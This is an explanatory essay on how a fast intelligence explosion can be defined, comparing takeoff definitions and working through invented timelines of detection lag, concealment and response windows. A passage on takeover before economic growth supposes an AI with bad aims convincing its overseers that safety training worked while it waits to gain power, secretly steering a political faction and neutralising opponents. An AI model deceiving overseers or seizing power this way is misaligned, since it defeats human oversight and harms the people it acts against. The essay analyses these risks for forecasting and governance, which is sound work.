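# Definitions of a fast intelligence explosion and the time available to detect and respond

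## What an intelligence explosion is and what a definition of a fast one must fix

An intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems helping to build better AI systems. People who expect one usually say it would be fast, but they do not all mean the same thing by "fast".

The name "intelligence explosion" comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how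 to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early arguments, traces the idea to a paper Good wrote in 1959. It also finds a looser precursor in Alan Turing, who in 1951 thought it probable that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Turing did not say how long this would take. Good's premises imply that better machines come after the first one, but not whether they come a week or a generation later.

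Good also left implicit a step that the philosopher Toby Ord spells out. One system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each should be able to build a more capable successor because each is better at intellectual work, including AI research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, follows recent usage in calling this process recursive self-improvement. He applies the term to cases ranging from those where people still do almost all of the work to those where AI does all of it, including cases where the gains soon fizzle out. So recursive self-improvement can happen without an explosion, and it can start before there is a machine like Good's, which surpasses everyone at everything.

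### The loop as researchers understand it in 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism as a feedback loop. AI systems that do research and development (R&D) add to the workforce that develops AI. The larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again.

The first part can be very large, because a company can run many copies of one system. Chan and colleagues estimate how many. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which is a working day for a person. Ten trillion divided by 500,000 gives 20 million researcher-days of work per day. They allow for a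 tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that a system with the research ability of a top expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems, and it covers only the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues grant that a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, and that people working on the same problem at the same time often duplicate each other's efforts.

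In the second part, the large workforce begins to grow. Chan and colleagues argue that if AI did all of the research, even the present rate of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Better chips have long run better tools for designing chips, so this kind of feedback is not new, but AI may do a larger share of the work of making its own successor.

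Several frictions slow this loop. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments need computing power and training needs data, and both may grow too slowly. Some tasks may resist automation and hold up everything else, and some steps take time. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on whether research labour grows fast enough to outweigh these frictions. The loop already operates to some degree. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that the company's models were improving 1.9 times faster than before October 2025, in large part because of AI.

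### Software improvements and hardware improvements

An AI system can help improve hardware or software, but software improvements feed back into AI research much faster. Hardware advances raise the quality and quantity of the chips used to train and run AI. Software advances improve data, algorithms, code and working processes, including by reducing the computation needed to train or run a model on the same chips. A laboratory can use an improved model in its own research almost at once. To benefit from hardware advances, companies have to manufacture the better chips and build new data centres, which typically takes years.

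For this reason Chan and colleagues concentrate on a software-driven intelligence explosion, which comes from software advances alone while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a usable test for it, which is whether the loop is strong enough to accelerate AI progress even with no growth in computing power or the number of human researchers.

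"Almost at once" describes only how soon a finished improvement is used, and making the improvement can still be slow. Chan and colleagues note that a frontier training run can take three months or more. They have no direct evidence on how far laboratories could avoid this delay, for instance by repeatedly improving one model after its main training.

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, says in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that a system cannot recursively self-improve unless it can also enhance its hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world. If he is right about hardware, every round of improvement has to wait for new hardware to be made, and the process is slow by almost anyone's standard. The limited data that Chan and colleagues cite suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if the experiments needed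 to find new methods require computing power in proportion to the size of frontier training runs. It is unclear whether they do. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at large scale, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small ones. Bentley's point about testing seems stronger for fields such as biology, where feedback comes slowly from the physical world, than for AI research, where an AI system can change code, run it and measure the result.

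### Why "fast" is ambiguous

Older terms are of little help in defining a fast intelligence explosion. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, lists singularity, hard and soft takeoff, and fast and slow takeoff as terms that people have used with overlapping and shifting meanings. Takeoff loosely means the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, for example, predicted a "slow takeoff" ending in growth that, in theory, accelerates without limit. He meant that progress would be continuous, without a sudden jump, not that it would leave plenty of time.

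Recent work describes an intelligence explosion more clearly but still does not define it exactly. Chan and colleagues define it as an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The paper's 22 authors include critics of the leading AI laboratories, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and people who work at those laboratories, such as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They propose, among other things, that governments require companies to report data that could be used to detect the onset of an intelligence explosion. In a note on the word "onset", they concede that making the concept precise "is tricky and remains an area for future work". A government that adopted the proposal now would receive figures on automation and the pace of progress, but there is no agreed value of either at which the explosion counts as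 having begun.

To be true or false, the claim that an intelligence explosion is fast must specify a start, an end, a quantity that grows, a way of measuring time, and an observer for whom the time is short. A hypothetical case shows how much each of these matters. A laboratory's progress begins to speed up at the start of 2031, and by the start of 2032 its systems exceed the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work.

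One way to define the start is by speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a threshold of this kind in Anthropic's safety policy. It is met when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) instead places the start at the point where a small improvement in AI's research ability raises research productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. A company could meet the speed threshold without ever reaching this point if its pace doubled and then stayed there. In the invented case, suppose the laboratory doubles its pace on 1 January 2031 and the process begins to amplify itself on 1 July. Even if everyone agrees on these events, the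 explosion takes twelve months under the speed definition and six under the other.

The choice of end point can matter even more. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists some of the end points people have in mind when they talk about how much time is left: an AI system with particular capabilities, an effect in the physical world, a takeover that everyone can see, or the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. These need not happen close together. Chan and colleagues point out that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much at first, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time. If the systems of January 2032 have no visible effect on the economy until 2034, one person can describe the same history as a one-year explosion and another as a three-year one.

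A definition must also specify what grows. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, the research output that AI delivers per unit of computing power on the tasks it has taken over. Ord observes that much recent modelling tracks efficiency. Strictly speaking, such models describe an explosion of labour, with ever more workers of the same ability, and he thinks an actual intelligence explosion has yet to be modelled. Suppose that during 2031 the laboratory's systems become a hundred times cheaper to run, while the share of research tasks they can perform rises from 80 to 88 per cent. Efficiency would have exploded, but capability would have grown by only a tenth. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how a single measure of software quality should weigh the two. Efficiency itself has no single rate of growth. They cite price data in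 which the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level chosen, and part of that fall came from cheaper hardware.

The speed of an intelligence explosion is most obviously measured in calendar time, but it can also be measured in economic growth or in the safety work that people and machines complete. If world output rises by 3 per cent in 2031, very little economic time has passed that year. Ord's worry about recursive self-improvement is also about relative speed. He expects that it would probably speed up AI capabilities more than safety research, deliberation inside the company, or society's ability to understand and respond. If capabilities advanced as much during 2031 as in the previous five years, and AI tools also made safety researchers five times as productive, progress would be no faster when measured in safety work.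 But a parliament still passing laws at its old pace would have one year to respond to as much progress as it previously had five years to handle.

A definition must also specify the observer, because different people learn of an acceleration at different times. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold described above, as Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR then spent eleven weeks inside the company, but in the public version of METR's report, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Cotra, who works at METR but had read only the public version, concluded in November that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the same threshold.

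### A timeline with its terms

The five choices make it possible to assign dates to the remaining terms. The dates below continue the invented case. The start is the doubling of the laboratory's pace, and the two observers are the laboratory's own managers and a government.

| Date | Event | Months since onset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2031 | AI's contribution doubles the laboratory's pace of progress | 0 |
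| 1 April 2031 | The managers have evidence strong enough to act on | 3 |
| 1 July 2031 | The laboratory shows the evidence to the government | 6 |
| 1 November 2031 | Last day on which a measure can still change the outcome | 10 |
| 1 January 2032 | The laboratory's systems exceed the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work | 12 |

The *onset* is the moment the acceleration begins under the chosen definition, here 1 January 2031. *Development time* is the time from the onset to the end point, here twelve months. *Detection* is the moment a given observer has evidence strong enough to act on, and the *detection lag* is the time from onset to detection, which is three months for the managers and six for the government. The government's lag has two causes. Nobody had clear evidence until April, and from April to July only people inside the laboratory had it. The three months from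 April to July are the *concealment period*. A concealment period can occur without bad intent, for example when a company spends a quarter checking its own figures.

The *point of no return* is the date after which the observer's measures can no longer change the outcome, in this example 1 November. For simplicity, the managers and the government share that date, though a laboratory that can switch off its own machines might be able to act later than a government that has to go through the courts. The *response window* is the time from detection to the point of no return, which equals the time from onset to the point of no return minus the detection lag. The managers' window is ten months minus three, or seven months, and the government's is ten minus six, or four. Someone who first hears of the explosion in December has no response window, even though the explosion will continue for weeks.

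*Response time* is the time an observer needs from detection until a measure takes effect. If the government needs six months to write and enforce a rule, the rule takes effect on 1 January 2032, two months too late. If the laboratory had shown its evidence in April, as soon as the managers had it, the same six-month response would have put the rule in force on 1 October, with a month to spare, although development time is twelve months in both cases.

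## Fast as a short time between two milestones

In the invented case above, twelve months pass between the day AI doubles the laboratory's pace and the day its systems exceed the best human experts. Under most definitions, an intelligence explosion is fast if little time separates two named events like these. Many of these definitions come from the older debate about takeoff, and they differ in which events they use and in whether they measure the gap in calendar time.

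### From human level to superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known definition in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a takeoff as starting when a machine reaches roughly human level, meaning the abilities of a representative adult with the information and tools available in a developed country. It ends at strong superintelligence, "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the book, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. These categories don't cover durations between days and months, such as three weeks.

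Bostrom distinguished slow, moderate and fast transitions by what people could still do during them. Over decades, governments and other institutions have time to react, and researchers can test each new system while it is too weak to cause an irreversible disaster. Over months or years, people can do something, but they have little time to analyse the situation or agree on anything complicated. Over minutes to days, almost nobody has time to think, so the outcome depends on earlier preparations and on what happens inside the project that gets there first. The moderate category includes both two months and nine years, although a parliament could pass several laws in nine years and probably none in two months.

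Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord instead call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days and slow if it takes years or decades. Bostrom would class both a six-month and a three-year takeoff as moderate, whereas they would call the first fast and the second slow. They also offer two end points, which could be years apart: AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas, or a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work.

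Bostrom's span contains another milestone, the crossover, after which the system itself, rather than people, supplies most of the effort that improves it. In his model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it ("optimisation power") divided by the difficulty of improving it further ("recalcitrance"). After the crossover, the effort grows with the system's own ability. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google to show how far an ordinary company is from this point. Suppose Google makes searching 10 per cent faster, and its employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working time on searches. They save 0.05 per cent of their time, so the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast, a feedback effect too small to notice.

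Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. According to the guide, his case is weakest for the stretch between human level and the crossover. He expected some of the easy gains in this stretch to come from a new human-level machine reading the whole internet, or from its owners buying much more hardware. A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion objected that developers would probably have used up such gains on the way to human level. Language models support this objection, since developers trained them on much of the internet's text long before the models could do most human work.

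A more basic difficulty is that a machine may never be at human level in any simple sense. In one hypothetical case, an AI system outperforms every mathematician in January 2028 but cannot run a small shop. By January 2031 it matches a typical adult at most intellectual work, but it forgets within a day whatever it learns on the job. On 1 March 2033 its developers fix the forgetting, its last weakness, and by 8 March the system surpasses all of humanity combined.

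This takeoff lasts a little over five years if measured from the mathematics milestone, and just over two years if measured from when the system matches people at most intellectual work. Both durations are moderate. If measured from when the system matches people at everything, the takeoff lasts one week, which is fast. "Roughly human level" fits 2031 best, but it could also refer to the other starting points. The choice matters because the one-week figure suggests that nobody had any warning, even though anyone who used the system in 2031 had two years' warning.

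The end point is also uncertain, because "contemporary humanity" could mean humanity in 2014 or humanity when the machine arrives, when people would have better tools and AI systems of their own. If everyone else keeps improving, a machine will surpass the humanity of 2014 before it surpasses the humanity of its own time, perhaps long before.

### Faster than the rest of the world

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers on the dangers of superintelligence, has a stricter idea of a hard takeoff, which he also calls "foom". In his version, a single AI system improves so quickly that the rest of the world can no longer control it. This requires both a short time and a large gap between one project and all the others. If a thousand companies' systems all became superintelligent over the same weekend and none pulled ahead, the takeoff would be fast in Bostrom's sense but not hard in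 Yudkowsky's.

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky argued that the time between the two milestones would be short. He expected that an AI rewriting its own methods of thinking would either stall, because each improvement made too little further improvement possible, or improve faster and faster. It would grow at a pace people could comfortably follow only if the returns from self-improvement diminished at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely.

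One reader asked how Yudkowsky could expect a hard takeoff to take an hour or a day but not six months, when he had also said nobody could calculate its course. Yudkowsky answered that a person can estimate how small a target is without predicting the path of the object that might hit it. The reader also objected that AI starts out on the human timescale, because people do the early work of improving it and go on building its parts. This objection seems stronger than the first for the early part of a takeoff, and the reader was asking only about "the first year or decade". It has less force once AI does most of the work of improving itself.

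The economist Robin Hanson disputes the gap between projects. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, by Hanson and Yudkowsky, recounts their arguments about it on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person in June 2011. Hanson returned to the subject in 2014. His opening essay in the book describes tools that help improve other tools, which in turn help improve the first ones. When such cycles are short and strong, the tools can improve especially quickly, but Hanson says these episodes usually end soon.

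Hanson later objected that a small project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world put together. To him, intelligence is only a name for being good at many mental tasks, and each task depends on many separate parts that somebody has to develop, so no single improvement would raise them all. If better software makes it easier to write software, outsiders benefit almost as much as the project does. The project can keep its discoveries secret, but then it earns nothing from them and has less money to grow. Hanson compares people who expect a local explosion to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and will involve iron and coal. That person might imagine one blacksmith forging an industry and using it to make everyone obey, when industry actually took thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

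Hanson thinks AI could make the world economy double within months, instead of the roughly fifteen years it takes now. This growth would be extremely fast in calendar time, but it would not involve a hard takeoff. His argument depends on outsiders getting improvements at about the same time as insiders, so it weakens if a laboratory uses its best systems on its own research for months before selling them. Even so, a lead of months is far from what Yudkowsky's definition requires, unless progress is so fast that a few months are enough to leave the world behind.

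### Doublings of world output

Paul Christiano defines takeoff speed by economic growth, without reference to human-level AI. A takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, also reports Christiano's prediction that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year doubling.

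The definition makes sense only if the four-year period is complete before the one-year doubling begins. Any year in which output doubles is part of some four-year period in which it at least doubles, so if the periods could overlap, nearly every takeoff would count as slow. At 3 per cent growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, which would already be very unusual for an economy. If output never doubles within a year, there is no takeoff in this sense, however intelligent the machines become.

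Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) presents Christiano's reasons and the main objections to them, with Yudkowsky commenting on Christiano's essay passage by passage. Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that would have almost as large an effect on the world. He expects AI that causes 50 per cent growth to come years before AI that causes 100 per cent growth.

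Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse system comes first but denies that it has almost the same effect. He points out that the Wright brothers' prototypes were not simply versions of their successful aeroplane that flew 80 per cent slower. He also expects rules and institutions to keep early AI from changing the economy much. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if most of the delay comes from approval. He mainly expects economic growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until AI kills everyone within seconds.

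Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about what chimpanzees imply for AI. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but almost no technology, which suggests to Yudkowsky that a small improvement in design can produce an enormous gain in ability. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers try to make every AI system useful, including the weaker ones. He has a point about the incentive, but it does not guarantee that developers can build useful weak systems, or that anyone will allow those systems to transform whole industries.

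Even if AI improves gradually, the takeoff may not be slow by Christiano's definition. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI grows quickly from such a small base that it hardly affects total output until it is about to dominate. A reply to it estimates how quickly AI output has to grow for this to happen. The reply assumes that AI can fully replace human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. In the table below, human output grows by 3 per cent a year and equals 100 in year 0. AI output in year 0 is 100 if it triples every year, and 12.5 in the column for tenfold growth.

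| Year | Human output | Total if AI output triples each year | Total if AI output grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 89 | 90 | 89 |
| −3 | 92 | 95 | 92 |
| −2 | 94 | 105 | 94 |
| −1 | 97 | 130 | 98 |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 113 |
| 1 | 103 | 403 | 228 |

When AI output triples each year, the total rises from 90 to 200 over four years and then doubles again in one, so the takeoff is slow. When AI output grows tenfold each year, the total rises by only 27 per cent over the four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff is fast. AI output grows at a constant rate in both columns, with no breakthrough or jump. The dividing line between slow and fast is a little more than a tripling each year.

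World output is also hard to measure when AI makes some goods much cheaper than others. Suppose people spend half their money on goods that AI can make and half on goods it cannot. If AI makes its half ten times cheaper, the old basket of goods costs 55 per cent of what it did, so the same spending buys 82 per cent more. If AI makes its half ten thousand times cheaper, the same spending buys only 100 per cent more, so measured output rises little further even though the prices of those goods are a thousand times lower than in the first case.

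Tobias Baumann, a researcher who writes about the long-term risks of AI, would instead track how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of world economic activity rises. He expects AI to overtake people in some fields long before others, so he does not want a definition that needs a single date when AI reaches human level. He also suggests measuring the span in economic time, or in political time, which passes faster when society changes faster.

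Suppose AI's share of economic activity rises from 10 to 90 per cent in eight years. If world output grows by 3 per cent a year, it completes about a third of a doubling in that time. If output doubles every two years, it completes four doublings, which would take 94 years at 3 per cent. In economic time, which counts these doublings, the change is very quick in the first case and rather slow in the second. This is not a sensible way to judge whether a parliament could keep up, but it is for competing businesses, because their own growth would speed up too.

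### A takeover before output rises

Economic definitions have a serious problem if AI takes political or military control before it changes the economy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that this could well happen. The abilities needed to take power may differ from those needed to raise world output, and the two sets may arrive at different times and take different lengths of time to have an effect.

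Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI might gain power before it speeds up economic growth. One very capable system that costs a million dollars a day to run could secretly direct a political faction, but AI has to be cheaper than people to replace workers across the economy. Growth also requires new products, factories and robots, and established firms resist newcomers. Conquest can be quicker, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years. An AI with bad aims might not have to conquer anyone. If it persuaded the people in charge that its safety training had worked and that the remaining critics were alarmists, it could wait while its position improved. Governments in a cold war might also keep their best AI off the market, so it would add little to measured output.

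He describes two futures in which the economic definition gives a perverse answer. In one, profitable AI products, public alarm and minor accidents all come years before the decisive moment, but new technology spreads so slowly that output growth jumps straight from 3 to 300 per cent a year. This counts as fast under Christiano's definition, even though people had years of warning. In the other, a government gathers the country's main computing centres into one project, which builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opponents. Because it is so expensive and some restrictions on it remain, world output still doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This counts as slow, even though the decisive events were over before the economic growth began.

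Baumann's measure does not solve the problem, because in the second future AI could gain control while doing almost no ordinary economic work, and its share of activity would then be close to zero.

Kokotajlo defines a takeoff as slower the more it meets five conditions in the period before AI could cause an irreversible loss of control: smaller failures give warning, AI systems differ from one another, many people are worried, progress is spread across many projects, and the world is already changing in strange and important ways. He admits that these conditions are imprecise, but he prefers a vague definition of what matters to an exact definition of something else. His definition therefore doesn't measure speed alone. A takeoff that lasted twenty years would count as rather fast if nobody worried and one project was far ahead.

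Kokotajlo also cites history. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet world output did not start growing quickly until around 1850. A critic replied that growth in Europe was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population grew by about 0.14 per cent a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.39 per cent a year over the next two centuries. Even the lower rate was exceptional, because a world population growing that quickly from 5000 BC to AD 1000 would have multiplied about 4,000 times, compared with a usual estimate of around 50. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported him less than he had thought. It still suggests that the leading country's output is a better early sign than world output. His argument about AI does not depend on the example, because the costs and delays he describes could still let power shift before growth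 accelerates.

### Shares of tasks and chains of capabilities

One way around the problem is to measure what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes a capability takeoff from an impact takeoff for this reason. His main measure of capability takeoff is the time from AI that could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that he estimates this time at about three years, with clearly superhuman AI less than a year later.

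That summary describes the span in terms of jobs. Measuring by tasks can give different dates than measuring by jobs, since an AI system able to do a fifth of every office worker's tasks may not be able to do anyone's whole job. AI should also automate the last tasks in Davidson's span more quickly than the first, because early systems speed up AI research a little and later ones do most of it.

This definition handles the mathematical system from the invented history well. Mathematicians' work makes up a tiny part of the value of all cognitive work, so a system that only does mathematics does not start Davidson's clock. But AI research is also a tiny part, so a system that could do all AI research and little else would not start the clock either. That is awkward, because AI would already be building its successors without human help.

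The *AI 2027* scenario, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, starts with AI research instead. In it, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August, a superintelligent AI researcher in November and general superintelligence in December, nine months after the first milestone. The authors have since revised their dates, and their later work starts from an "automated coder", which could replace a company's entire coding staff. Separate milestones let a reader accept one step and dispute another. A sceptic might accept the superhuman coder, for example, but think that AI will need far more than five months after that to develop good judgement about which experiments to run.

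The invented history shows how much the choice of definition matters. Suppose AI could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks in January 2030 and all of them on 1 March 2033, when it stopped forgetting. Suppose also that world output grew by 3 per cent a year until the end of 2033, then doubled in 2034.

| Definition | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, human level at most work | January 2031 | 8 March 2033 | Just over two years: moderate |
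| Bostrom, human level at everything | 1 March 2033 | 8 March 2033 | One week: fast |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord, near human level | January 2031 | 8 March 2033 | Just over two years: slow |
| Davidson | January 2030 | 1 March 2033 | Just over three years |
| Christiano | No clock: he compares doublings | No clock | No four-year doubling before 2034: fast |

Whether this history counts as a hard takeoff under Yudkowsky's definition depends on how far behind other projects were, which the history does not include. If ten companies reached superintelligence in the same week, it would not count.

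### Slow, soon and continuous

Christiano's term "slow" causes confusion because most people take it to mean that powerful AI is a long way off. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that, other things being equal, a slow takeoff should bring superintelligence sooner than a sudden one. In a slow takeoff, AI systems of middling ability already help to build better ones and earn money that pays for more computing power, whereas in a sudden takeoff, AI contributes little to its own development until near the end.

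In one invented history, limited but useful AI systems double world output between 2030 and 2034, and output doubles again during 2035. In another, AI remains a minor tool until a breakthrough in 2045, after which output doubles within a year. The first takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition and the second is fast, but the slow one reaches its one-year doubling ten years earlier.

Yudkowsky thinks it is unfair to say that a slow takeoff comes sooner, because the comparison assumes that the sudden breakthrough comes late. Someone who believes in sudden breakthroughs may expect one in 2031, before weaker systems have had time to spread through the economy, and in that case the fast takeoff comes first. He is right that Christiano's definition does not determine the date, so a slow takeoff can come sooner but need not. People who disagree about the kind of takeoff usually disagree about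 the date as well.

A takeoff described as "slow" can still be short. Christiano once compared a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. One participant in the discussion of his essay estimated that the Industrial Revolution lasted 150 years, which would shrink to a year and a half at 100 times the speed. Another participant thought Christiano had more like five to ten years in mind.

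Continuous progress has no jumps, but it can still be extremely rapid, just as a car can pass through every speed from 0 to 100 kilometres an hour in three seconds. Suppose, as in an example from the discussion of "slow" takeoff, that AI needs 3 × 10³³ computing operations in training before it can transform the economy, and 10³⁴ to become superintelligent. Developers reach both levels by steadily enlarging their training runs, without any breakthrough. The second figure is only about three times the first, so this smooth takeoff might take just a year.

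A takeoff can also start discontinuously but be slow in Bostrom's sense. This would happen if a single discovery took AI from far below human level to human level overnight, and superintelligence followed thirty years later.

Some people use "continuous" for progress that matches what an observer would expect from past trends. This definition is harder to apply because the expectation depends on how far back the observer looks. Someone who extrapolated from eighteenth-century progress would have been surprised by the nineteenth century, even though it contained no obvious jump.

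Several participants in the same discussion preferred to give numbers. One proposed stating three periods in years: from now to AI that transforms the world, from there to full human-level AI, and from there to superhuman AI. In mid-2024, that participant's figures were 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and a friend's were 4, 2 and 0.1. The friend expected superhuman AI about three years later than the participant did, but only about five weeks after human-level AI, compared with the participant's six months.

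## Fast as years of progress compressed into months

If two milestones are close together, AI could pass from one to the other in a year without improving any faster than it did the year before. Rate-based definitions avoid this problem by comparing the pace of progress with a normal pace. Chan and colleagues use such a definition, in which years of advances arrive in months or less.

In the hypothetical case of the laboratory whose systems surpass the best experts in January 2032, development time is twelve months. The laboratory made two years of progress in that time if it worked at double its old pace throughout 2031, and almost ten years of progress if it reached ten times its old pace within days. Because the milestone dates are the same in both scenarios, a definition based on milestones would count them as equally fast.

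### Speed, duration and amount

The *progress multiplier* is how many times faster AI progress runs with AI's help than without it. If researchers would need a year without AI to cut the cost of training a model to a third of what it was, and with AI's help they do it in four months, the multiplier is three.

The amount of progress also depends on how long the speed-up lasts. A tenfold speed-up that lasts two weeks produces 20 weeks' worth of progress, 18 weeks more than at the normal pace. In the table below, progress made is the multiplier times the duration, and the gain is that progress minus the duration.

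| Multiplier | Duration | Progress made | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 weeks | 20 weeks | 18 weeks |
| 10 | 3 months | 2.5 years | 2.25 years |
| 100 | 2 weeks | Nearly 4 years | Nearly 4 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 2 years | 1 year |
| 2 | 10 years | 20 years | 10 years |

In the first row, AI makes a year's progress every five weeks, but the whole episode brings less than five months of progress. It counts as an explosion only if "years into months" describes a speed rather than an amount. The amount seems the better reading, since years of progress must actually happen to be compressed into months. The last row has the largest gain in the table, but few people would call a doubling spread over a decade an explosion.

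Chan and colleagues do not specify how many years of progress are compressed into how many months. The phrase could describe two years of progress in eleven months, which requires an average of 2.2 times the usual rate, or ten years in one month, which requires 120 times. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, already raises the question of how big, how long and how fast an explosion has to be, and the question has no natural answer.

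A multiplier can also change during the explosion. If it climbs steadily from one to ten over a year, its average is 5.5, so the year contains five and a half years of progress. A company that quoted only the final figure would imply ten years of progress, almost twice the actual amount. In Chan and colleagues' illustration, the pace also climbs, reaching ten times today's only after about a year and a half of full automation.

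### How much progress in how little time

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published several numerical estimates. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated that once AI had fully automated AI research, there was about a 60 per cent chance that software improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that they would compress more than ten years. The same model can therefore give a probability of 60 or 20 per cent for an intelligence explosion, depending on how much compression the term requires.

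The result depends heavily on how much more efficient software can become before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden estimated the limit by interviewing people about possible improvements and asking others to review the answers. In an online discussion of the paper, one of them agreed that the true uncertainty is far wider than the range in the model, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. Extending the range downwards as well would make progress more likely to stop early, so the 60 per cent could rise or fall.

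Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, set no minimum speed for an intelligence explosion because they think any threshold would be fairly arbitrary. They also do not require progress to accelerate, which they define as each advance of a given size taking less time than the one before. If AI replaced human researchers and made progress ten times faster, they could still call the result an explosion even if the pace then stayed constant. They think the initial jump in speed could be anything from twofold to a hundredfold.

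Their three types differ in what AI has to improve. Better software alone may be enough. If not, AI may also have to design better chips and, if that still falls short, AI and robots may have to build more chip factories. The table gives their estimates of the chance that progress would accelerate after full automation, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation and war. Its last column shows how far each addition could increase effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency.

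| Type of explosion | Main delay in the added part | Chance of acceleration | Possible further increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | 10¹³ times |
| Software and chip technology | Many months to produce a stock of new chips | About 75% | Another 10⁶ times |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | Years to build factories | About 90% | Another 10⁵ times on Earth |

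Effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year, so a 10¹³-fold increase equals 13 years of progress at that pace. In the scenario that Davidson and colleagues call rapid, software alone raises effective compute at least a millionfold within months, which equals at least six years of progress. Davidson and colleagues set no threshold, but this scenario comfortably fits Chan and colleagues' definition. In the other two scenarios Davidson and colleagues describe, AI far beyond human ability arrives only after long delays and an expansion of industry.

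Davidson and colleagues also consider a theoretical limit, not a forecast, in which effective compute doubles every day. It would then grow a thousandfold in ten days, compared with about 150 weeks at the recent pace, a multiplier of around 100. Developers can test some improvements to a finished model within a day, and fruit flies, which build small brains, can double their numbers in days. But Davidson and colleagues concede that a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary programs, so the comparison doesn't show that factories could make general-purpose chips that fast.

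MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, which implies that technology in general would advance more than ten times as fast. To convey the speed, they imagine the last hundred years happening at ten times the pace. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, would have taken three months, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

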